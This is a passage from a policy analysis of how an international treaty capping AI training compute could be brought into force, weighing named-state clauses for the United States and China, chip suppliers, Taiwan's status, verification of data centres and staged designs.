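| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Five ratifications, three from member states of the Council | Neither is required, and China cannot yet join |
| Miotti's draft, 2023 | Any two ratifications | Neither is required |
| Scher and colleagues' draft, 2025 | None stated | Both run the agreement |
| Online version of that draft | None stated | Both have reserved council seats |
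| Scholefield and colleagues' proposal, 2025 | None stated | Both would have to join for it to be effective |
| Finke's scenario, 2026 | None stated | Both assumed to sign |

### Who could build the restricted systems

An AI treaty needs any state that could defeat its purpose by staying out. The United States and China both could, because nearly all the leading AI developers are in one or the other.

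Scher and colleagues measured this roughly by adding up the people whom six developers credited for major models in 2024 and 2025. The American developers OpenAI, Google and Meta credited 2,164 people, about 80% of the total, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot credited 544. The count leaves out Anthropic and xAI, both American, because they publish too little detail. Companies also differ in whom they credit, and some of Google's researchers work in London.

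Computing power was similarly concentrated. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of the capacity in their worldwide dataset in early 2025, and China about 15%. The dataset covered only a minority of the world's AI chips, and developers have built much more since, so these figures are a better guide to the countries' ranking than to their current shares.

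Chinese developers are close behind American ones, even though China's share looks small. Finke uses a 2026 estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated the gap at about six months and concluded that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about that time. A treaty that bound only the United States would therefore soon fail, and one that bound only China would not slow the United States.

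The next countries are much further behind. If the United States and China both stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, Scher and colleagues think another country would reach the present frontier in "a couple of years". They give no detailed forecast and say nobody knows how far that frontier is from superintelligence. If their estimate is roughly right, a treaty could be useful at first with only two members, but it would need many more to last for the decades they want.

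The number of states an AI treaty would need would also grow. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years and 4 × 10²² in five. Their draft restricts research partly to slow this trend. A list of capable states drawn up in 2026 could go out of date much faster than the test ban's 1996 list.

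A lower cap is also easier to break. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and could do 10²² FLOP of training in around a week. The table scales those figures up to a four-week training run.

| Size of training run | Where the number appears | H100 chips needed for four weeks | Cost of the chips at 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | The ban in Miotti's draft and in Scher and colleagues' | 400 | $12.5 million |
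| 10²⁵ FLOP | The EU's threshold for AI models with "systemic risk" | 4,000 | $125 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | The reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order on AI | 40,000 | $1.25 billion |

These estimates are too low because they leave out buildings, electricity, staff and failed attempts, and because large groups of chips work less efficiently than small ones. Even so, most governments could afford to break a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, though far fewer could afford to compete at 10²⁶ or above. Breaking the lower cap would not necessarily be dangerous, because Scher and colleagues chose a level at which they expect models trained with 2025 methods to be harmless. But a treaty with that cap would have to deal with dozens of possible violators, compared with a handful if it restricted only the largest training runs.

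### Who supplies the chips

A country with enough money can build a data centre more easily than it can obtain the chips for it. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt centre allows twelve. The specialised chips come from a few companies in a few places.

Scher and colleagues list eleven hardware companies as the most relevant. Five are American (counting Google's chip division), two are Chinese, two are South Korean, one is Taiwanese and one is Dutch. The table shows what each mainly contributes.

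| Step | Companies | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States |
| | Huawei | China |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC | Taiwan |
| | Samsung | South Korea |
| | Intel | United States |
| | SMIC | China |
| Lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon | ASML | Netherlands |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung | South Korea |
| | Micron | United States |

TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips. ASML is the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has not allowed it to export them to China. China has companies at most steps in chip production, but it lacks the best equipment.

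Unlike the United States and China, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea are not close to building the most capable AI systems. They matter because their companies could supply a country that refused to join the treaty, or decline to. Scher and colleagues' draft denies non-members any AI chips whose unsupervised use could lead to superintelligence. This can work only if the supplying countries' governments join or cooperate. A simpler treaty, in which each member only limited training on its own territory, could begin without them.

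Controlling suppliers also does nothing about chips that customers already have. Scher and colleagues stress that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the world's stock, so their draft requires each member to find the chips on its own soil. A country with no chip industry could matter a good deal if it had large data centres and kept them outside the agreement.

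### Taiwan

Taiwan is probably the most important supplier, and the hardest to include as a party. China regards it as a province, most governments do not recognise it as a state, and it has had no seat at the United Nations since 1971. Miotti's draft is open to "all States", but its depositary is the UN Secretary-General, who in practice does not accept ratifications from Taiwan, so Taiwan could not join. A clause that named Taiwan among the required states would probably drive China away.

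The test ban's formula avoided this problem. Taiwan had six nuclear power reactors in 1996 but is not one of the 44 states in Annex 2, because it did not belong to the Conference on Disarmament.

Scher and colleagues suggest using Taiwan's approach to nuclear inspections as a model. Taiwan says it considers itself bound by the principles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Taiwan could make a similar declaration about AI and open its chip factories to inspection.

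This idea is workable, but the precedent is weaker than they suggest. They write that Taiwan never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the government in Taipei signed it in 1968 and ratified it in 1970, when it still held China's seat at the United Nations. The later arrangement preserved a commitment Taiwan had made as a recognised government. An AI treaty would require a new commitment from Taiwan, which Beijing would have to tolerate.

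The World Trade Organization is another precedent. Its rules admit customs territories as well as states, so Taiwan was able to join in January 2002, a few weeks after China, and both are still members. Under either arrangement, Taiwan's cooperation would rest on a separate undertaking and would not count toward the treaty's ratifications.

### Who has signed the declarations

Declarations are not binding, but they give some idea of which governments are willing to act together. The best known come from a series of international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* records that the United States and Britain declined to endorse the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025. A year later, more than 80 states and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration.

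The most recent text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, came from outside that series. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November 2026. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

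| Declaration | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Yes | No |
| Paris summit declaration, February 2025 | No | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | No | No |

In three years the two governments have gone through every possible combination of signing and declining, so neither has consistently refused. Some of the variation reflects domestic politics. The Biden administration signed the first two declarations and the Council of Europe's convention, while the Trump administration turned down the Paris text three weeks after taking office.

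The Paris Call is more specific than most declarations. It promises outside testing of AI systems "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but it sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Both governments stayed away from even this mild text, which is weak evidence that they would reject a cap on training. It is weak because a government may stay out of a French initiative for reasons that have little to do with its terms, and because neither government has yet had to respond to a proposal that would bind its main rival equally.

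That kind of proposal is more likely to come out of direct talks. In 2024 the United States and China agreed to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons. In May 2026 their leaders met in Beijing and agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. The dialogue is far from a treaty negotiation, but it includes the two governments that almost every draft depends on, which neither the Paris Call nor the Council of Europe's convention has brought together.

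## Deciding whether to name states, and drafting the clause

The talks that the American and Chinese leaders agreed to in May 2026 have moved a little further. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that after a three-day summit in Washington in September, the two governments promised a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. The summit brought no major breakthrough. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) described AI as a shared risk but pointed to the competition between the two countries.

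None of this limits what anyone may build. If such talks ever produce a treaty with real limits, its drafters will have to decide whether it should take effect only after both governments ratify it.

### The case for naming the United States and China

Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept burdensome limits while its main rival stays free of them. The United States would give up a lead of about seven months, and China would give up its chance to catch up. A clause that names both lets each ratify without the risk of being the only one to stop.

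Other arrangements can provide that assurance. Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, notes that governments usually complete a bilateral treaty by exchanging their ratifications, so neither has to go first. The US Senate can also attach conditions to its consent, and the president cannot ratify without accepting them. If an AI treaty did not name China, the Senate could make China's ratification a condition of its consent, as it considered doing with Russia's over the Chemical Weapons Convention. Such a condition would hold up only the United States, whereas a named-state clause delays the treaty for every country that has ratified.

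A treaty without the two powers would also not bind the leading developers. Scher and colleagues therefore call both countries essential to any deal. This is a good reason to want them in the treaty, but it does not show that naming them would make them join. The test-ban treaty named both, and neither has ratified it.

Scher and colleagues also expect that a coalition led by the two powers could attract nearly all other states by offering them security and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing sanctions on those that refused. If they are right, a treaty needs to name only two countries, because the rest will follow. The nuclear record gives some reason for doubt. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty from the start, yet four countries built nuclear weapons outside it.

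### The case against

Naming a state in the clause gives it a veto over whether the treaty takes effect. This matters less for the United States and China than it did for Egypt or Iran in the test-ban treaty, because limits on training would achieve little without those two countries, whether or not the treaty named them. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, even after the treaty took effect, either country could veto a decision by its technical staff or an inspection of a suspicious site in a third country.

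A named-state clause adds a veto over everything else in the treaty. Other governments might be ready to set up an agency, register their AI chips and pay for verification research. Under a clause like Article XIV, they would have to wait or make a separate arrangement, as the test ban's signatories did with the Preparatory Commission.

A fixed list can also miss countries that become AI developers after it is drafted. This is a limited problem, because the list only needs to cover the states whose absence at the start would make the limits pointless, and other countries can join as they catch up. The problem grows if the treaty takes many years to enter into force.

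Drafters could define the required states by capability instead of by name. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar for its 35-member Board of Governors, where 13 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). But in a clause on entry into force, updating the list would give a veto to each country that newly qualified. It would be safer to let the states that have ratified remove names but not add any. This suggestion is an inference from the test ban's fixed list, and none of the published AI drafts contains such a rule.

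A government that knows a treaty depends on it can also demand more in return for ratifying, as Russia did over the Kyoto Protocol. Washington and Beijing already know how much an AI treaty would depend on them, so they could bargain hard under any clause. But a named-state clause lets them bargain again after the negotiations have ended, when other governments have committed themselves. The country that is ahead in AI would probably have more bargaining power, since it loses less by waiting. Both could ask for many concessions, because the September summit dealt with AI alongside tariffs, coal purchases and exports of rare earths.

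India was angry at being listed after it had refused to join, so a further precaution would be to name only governments that have agreed to be named. If either power objected, that would be a warning that it did not intend to ratify.

### What delay would cost

The test ban has survived a thirty-year wait partly because a nuclear explosion in 2026 is much the same as one in 1996. Limits on AI training would become outdated much faster, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall. The table applies that rate to the waits of four earlier treaties, starting with a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train on the day an AI treaty opens for signature.

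| If an AI treaty waited as long as | Time from opening to entry into force | Computing power then needed for the same ability |
|---|---|---|
| The Paris Agreement | 6 months | 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| The Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1 year 8 months | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| The Chemical Weapons Convention | 4 years 3 months | 9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| The Kyoto Protocol | 6 years 11 months | 5 × 10²² FLOP |

Suppose the treaty bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP. After a wait as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention's, a developer could match the original model's ability without breaking the ban. This calculation assumes the trend stays steady, but it could speed up or slow down. Restrictions on research could slow it, but only after the treaty enters into force.

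Scher and colleagues give two other reasons not to wait. AI chips will spread to more places, which makes them harder to find. And once somebody has trained a dangerous model, controlling training is no longer enough. Governments would also have to control the running of AI systems, which needs more intrusive inspections.

These are strong arguments for an early agreement, but they count only partly against naming states. A treaty that took effect quickly without the United States and China would not slow the leading developers either, so most of the harm from delay would come from those two governments' failure to agree. The rest would come from the clause, which would delay work that the other members could have done in the meantime.

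### Where the nuclear comparison is weak

No instrument can detect a training run from thousands of kilometres away, as a seismic station can detect a nuclear test. Large data centres are easy enough to find, because they use so much power and companies like to announce them. Scher (2025) said in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that one H100 chip draws about as much power as an average home, so a centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a medium-sized or large town. Small centres are much harder to find, and he was unsure whether governments could find them all.

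Finding a building does not show what its chips are doing. The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one, and Scher said research on telling the two apart was at an early stage. One method would have inspectors repeat a small part of the declared work on other machines and compare the results. Another would limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data, which hampers large training runs much more than ordinary use. Both would need the owner's cooperation or access to the site.

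This difference affects the choice of clause. The test ban's monitoring network works before entry into force because most of it can detect tests from outside the country concerned. An AI treaty would depend far more on inspectors inside data centres, and governments are unlikely to admit them before the treaty requires it. Waiting would therefore harm an AI treaty more than it has harmed the test ban. Scher's talk supports the point about detection, but the conclusion about entry into force is an inference from it.

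The number of required states also differs greatly. Suppose each government has a 70% chance of ratifying and decides independently. Two named states would both ratify 49% of the time, but all 44 would ratify only about once in 6.5 million attempts. If the two states always made the same decision, both would ratify 70% of the time.

A treaty can be blocked even when only two states need to ratify it. START II, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, never entered into force, which Wasil and colleagues attribute to disagreements between the two countries. Both legislatures approved it, but the Russian parliament set conditions on missile defence that the United States never met.

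Scher listed other differences in his talk. Governments own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build most advanced AI. More powerful AI is both more useful and more dangerous, and many people do not yet see it as a danger. He compared the market for the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol restricted, about $10 billion, with the stock-market value of the chip designer Nvidia, about $4 trillion. This exaggerates the gap because it compares sales with a company's value, but AI firms clearly have far more to lose from a cap than chemical makers did. AI companies are unlikely to help a treaty the way American chemical manufacturers helped the Chemical Weapons Convention unless the treaty also restricts trade with countries that don't join.

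AI differs from nuclear weapons in a way that could make agreement easier. Nuclear weapons give a country an advantage over its rivals, but Scher argues that a superintelligence nobody can control would destroy its builder too. A government that believed this would have less reason to cheat and might even stop on its own. In 2025, however, he and his colleagues judged that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

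### Five clauses

The clauses below are illustrations written for comparison, not proposals by any government. Each would belong to a treaty that caps AI training and provides for inspections of data centres. Every clause that needs a number of states uses ten, so that the results differ only because of the type of condition.

| Type of clause | Wording |
|---|---|
| Two names | This treaty enters into force 60 days after the United States and China have both ratified it. |
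| Two names and a number | This treaty enters into force 60 days after ten states, including the United States and China, have ratified it. |
| Plain number | This treaty enters into force 60 days after any ten states have ratified it. |
| Share of computing power | This treaty enters into force 60 days after ten states that together host at least 55% of the world's AI computing power have ratified it. |
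| Named list with a waiver | This treaty enters into force 60 days after the United States, China, the Netherlands and South Korea have ratified it. If that has not happened one year after the treaty opens for signature, the states that have ratified, if there are at least ten, may bring it into force among themselves by a two-thirds vote. It does not bind a state that votes against until all four have ratified. |

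The 55% figure follows the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. The named list adds two countries that make chips or chip-making machines, and leaves out Taiwan because China would probably object. The last sentence of the waiver comes from Ramaker's staged plan of June 1996.

### Four tests

The test assumes that ten other states, including the Netherlands and South Korea, ratify within a year whatever the United States and China do. It gives the United States 75% of the world's AI computing power and China 15%, their shares in early 2025. It also assumes that a party can withdraw on 12 months' notice, as in Scher and colleagues' draft, and that any vote on a waiver succeeds. The results follow from these assumptions and the clause's wording.

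| Case | Clause | In force? | Whom it binds | What stays unrestrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US Senate refuses, and China holds back | Two names; two names and a number; share of computing power | No | Nobody | Every developer |
| | Plain number | Yes | The ten other states | American and Chinese developers |
| | Named list with a waiver | After a year | The ten other states | American and Chinese developers |
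| China ratifies without the United States | Two names; two names and a number; share of computing power | No | Nobody | Every developer |
| | Plain number | Yes | China and the ten | American developers |
| | Named list with a waiver | After a year | The ten, and China unless it votes against | American developers, and Chinese ones if China votes against |
| Both powers have joined, and an outside state reaches the frontier | All five | Yes | Both powers and the ten | The outside state's developers |
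| The United States ratifies before China, then revokes within the first year | Two names; two names and a number | No | Nobody | Every developer |
| | Plain number; share of computing power | Yes | The ten, and the United States until its notice runs out | Chinese developers now, American ones a year later |
| | Named list with a waiver | After a year | The ten other states | American and Chinese developers |

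No clause restrains American developers for long unless the United States wants to stay in the treaty. The clauses differ mainly in how they affect everyone else and in which countries risk being bound alone.

The plain number would probably discourage the states that matter most, even though it looks best in the table because it always produces a treaty in force. If China ratified first, the treaty would stop Chinese developers while American ones carried on, and Beijing could foresee this. The likely result is a treaty among countries with no leading developers, much as the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons has no nuclear-armed members. That may be acceptable for a treaty on sharing information, but it would defeat the purpose of a cap on training.

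The effect of requiring a share of computing power, which seems more objective, depends heavily on the figure chosen. At 55%, the United States has a veto because the rest of the world hosts only about 25%, but China does not. The treaty could therefore enter into force with the United States and nine small partners, and the Senate would never accept that without adding a condition about China. To require China as well, the share would have to be above 85%. To let the two powers start without any particular third country, it could be no higher than 90%. The estimates are too uncertain to support such a narrow range, and governments could argue for years about how much computing power each country hosts.

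Requiring a minimum number of ratifications as well as the two named states changes none of the results, and it could delay the treaty after both powers had ratified. Its benefit would be political, since it makes the treaty look less like a private bargain. The waiver does more, because it gives both powers a deadline, after which the others can bring the treaty into force without them, and it does not trap China. But a treaty without the two powers would still not effectively limit frontier AI.

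For costly limits, then, the best of the five wordings is the one that names two states and gives no number. Scholefield and colleagues report that some earlier proposals also consider a two-state treaty more feasible in the short term than a multilateral one. The preference for this wording over the other four is based on the table, not on their review.

### Revocation, withdrawal and later developers

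Under the two-name clause, a government that ratifies early can change its mind without notice while it waits, as Russia did with the test ban. The simplest remedy is for both governments to deposit their ratifications on the same day, which would be impossible to arrange with 44 states. The treaty could also bar states from taking back a ratification for two years after depositing it. Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, provisions on consent and entry into force apply from the adoption of the text, so there is a good argument that this rule would apply before the treaty took effect.

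If the United States withdrew after entry into force, the treaty would normally survive and China would remain bound. Such an arrangement can then decay, as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did. Wasil and colleagues recount that the United States left in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. The other parties kept supporting the deal, and Iran complied at first but gradually stopped keeping its commitments. An AI treaty that names two states in its entry clause should therefore also name them in its exit clause, and let either suspend the limits on the day the other leaves.

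No entry clause deals with an outside country that reaches the frontier later. Finke sees this as a likely case for invoking Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which allows withdrawal after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. But drafters who have discussed the possibility can hardly call it unforeseen, so they would do better to provide for it in the text.

Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, to match the fastest construction time for a frontier data centre. With a year's notice, an outsider could build a data centre and start training before a party was free to respond. But short notice also makes it easier for a party to leave for bad reasons. Scher and colleagues prefer a full year, during which the departing state would have to give up its large groups of AI chips or make them unusable. They would rely instead on stopping the outsider, first with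 export controls and sanctions, and as a last resort with sabotage or military strikes, which is a lot to ask of governments that have not yet agreed on a cap.

### How the United States could join

If the agreement counts as a treaty under American law, a clause that names the United States gives a veto to 34 senators, just over a third of the Senate. In 1999 the test ban received 48 votes, 19 short of the 67 needed when every senator votes.

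Mulligan explains that the United States makes most of its international commitments by other routes.

| Route | Approval needed | Binding under international law? |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate | Yes |
| Congressional-executive agreement | A majority in both houses of Congress | Yes |
| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | None from Congress | Yes |
| Non-binding instrument | None from Congress | No |

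A majority in both houses is a lower threshold than the two-thirds Senate vote a treaty needs, but the Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate on a bill. A president can make an agreement without Congress, but only on matters within the president's own powers.

A federal statute on arms control narrows the choice. The text on govinfo forbids government action under any Act that would oblige the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", unless the obligation comes through a treaty or Congress passes further legislation. It is unclear whether the rule covers a cap on AI training. A cap on commercial models hardly looks like a limit on armaments, but Scholefield and colleagues would ideally cover military models too, and the statute seems to fit those better. Even if the statute applied, Congress could approve the agreement by legislation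 instead of a treaty, as it did in 1972 with a joint resolution approving an interim agreement with the Soviet Union that froze the number of missile launchers.

Congress would probably have to act on a training cap anyway. Mulligan notes that many agreements bind the United States internationally but create no duties that American courts can enforce until Congress passes a law. A president might be able to promise an incident channel or an exchange of information without Congress, but would almost certainly need legislation to stop private companies from using their own chips or to let foreign inspectors into their buildings.

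Beijing might prefer a two-thirds Senate vote, as a sign that the commitment would outlast one president. But Senate approval did not stop the United States from leaving the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. A domestic law capping training would be harder to undo, because it would stay in effect until Congress repealed it. China's best assurance may therefore be the implementing law, whichever route the agreement takes. This is a judgement about incentives, and no Chinese official has said so publicly in the sources on the recent talks.

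The clause should not specify how the United States approves the agreement domestically. International law makes no distinction between a treaty and a binding executive agreement, so the text can refer to states that have "consented to be bound". If the clause required Senate approval, the treaty would depend on an American constitutional requirement for every other country too.

### Starting the institution before the limits

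A sixth design separates the parts of the treaty that need the two powers from the parts that do not. It could read as follows:

1. Part One sets up an agency, a register of AI chips and a system for reporting serious incidents. It enters into force 60 days after any five states have ratified the treaty.
2. Part Two limits training and provides for inspections. It takes effect 60 days after the United States and China have both accepted it, and it binds every party that has accepted it.
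3. If either of the two withdraws from Part Two, any other party may suspend its own obligations under Part Two from the same day.

If the Senate refused, the ten willing states would still have an agency. China could accept Part Two first without having to stop alone. If the United States accepted Part Two and then changed its mind, the limits would not start, but the agency's work would continue. If an outside country reached the frontier, the agency might at least have noticed the chips going there.

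The nearest precedent is the history of nuclear inspections. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave the agency its current main job, entered into force 13 years later. The agency's founding statute needed 18 ratifications, including at least three from five named states: Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. That rule ensured that some important countries took part, but none of the five could block the statute alone. The Non-Proliferation Treaty then required ratification by three named states. Scher and colleagues expect that separate agreements would cover different parts of their draft, as these agreements do for nuclear weapons.

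Climate treaties followed a similar path. Scholefield and colleagues describe framework conventions, which start with general duties and leave the details to later agreements called protocols. The United Nations climate convention of 1992 took effect after 50 ratifications, and the limits on emissions came later, in the Kyoto Protocol. The United States joined the convention but not the protocol.

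In these precedents, separate treaties created the institution and set the limits. Putting both in one text would let governments see from the start what they would be expected to accept later. It would also follow advice from the legal scholars Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, that any framework convention on AI should list its likely protocols in advance, with dates for negotiating them. But a government willing to join an agency might refuse to sign a text that already contains a cap.

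The first stage could also leave the agency with little to inspect. Without the United States and China, its members would host only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. The agency could not inspect data centres in other countries and has no equivalent of a seismic network, so it would depend on reports from chip makers. Scher guesses that about three factories make all the main AI processors, so records of their shipments would be valuable. But the most important factories belong to TSMC in Taiwan, and Taiwan probably could not join.

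Early members would also pay for the agency and disclose where their chips are without getting the main benefit, while the leading developers disclosed nothing. A register of chip locations would interest spies and, in a war, military planners. Scher and colleagues' draft would have the United States and China pay the regular budget, so a first stage without them would need other funding.

If the two powers did join Part One, they might use it to put off Part Two. Governments could point to the agency as proof of progress, and a member that disliked the limits could withhold funding, as the United States did with some of the test ban's inspection work. Majority voting would make obstruction harder, but it might also deter Washington and Beijing from joining.

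Under this design, either the United States or China could still block the limits in Part Two, perhaps for thirty years, and the cap would be useless long before then. The treaty could reduce that risk by making the second condition expire. After three years, for example, the members of Part One could meet and replace it by a two-thirds vote, perhaps dropping a name or updating the cap. Any new limits would bind only the states that accepted them, so no government would have to stop before its rival unless it had agreed to.

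The preparatory work would matter more than the clause's wording. Scher and colleagues sketch a path in which the United States and China first warn each other before large training runs and test ways of checking how chips are used, and only then accept a cap. The two governments could start this under a non-binding arrangement like the incident channel of September 2026, which would need neither Senate approval nor a clause on entry into force. If the checks worked, each government would have better evidence that the other could keep to a limit. If they failed, ratification by both would bring into force a cap that neither could verify.
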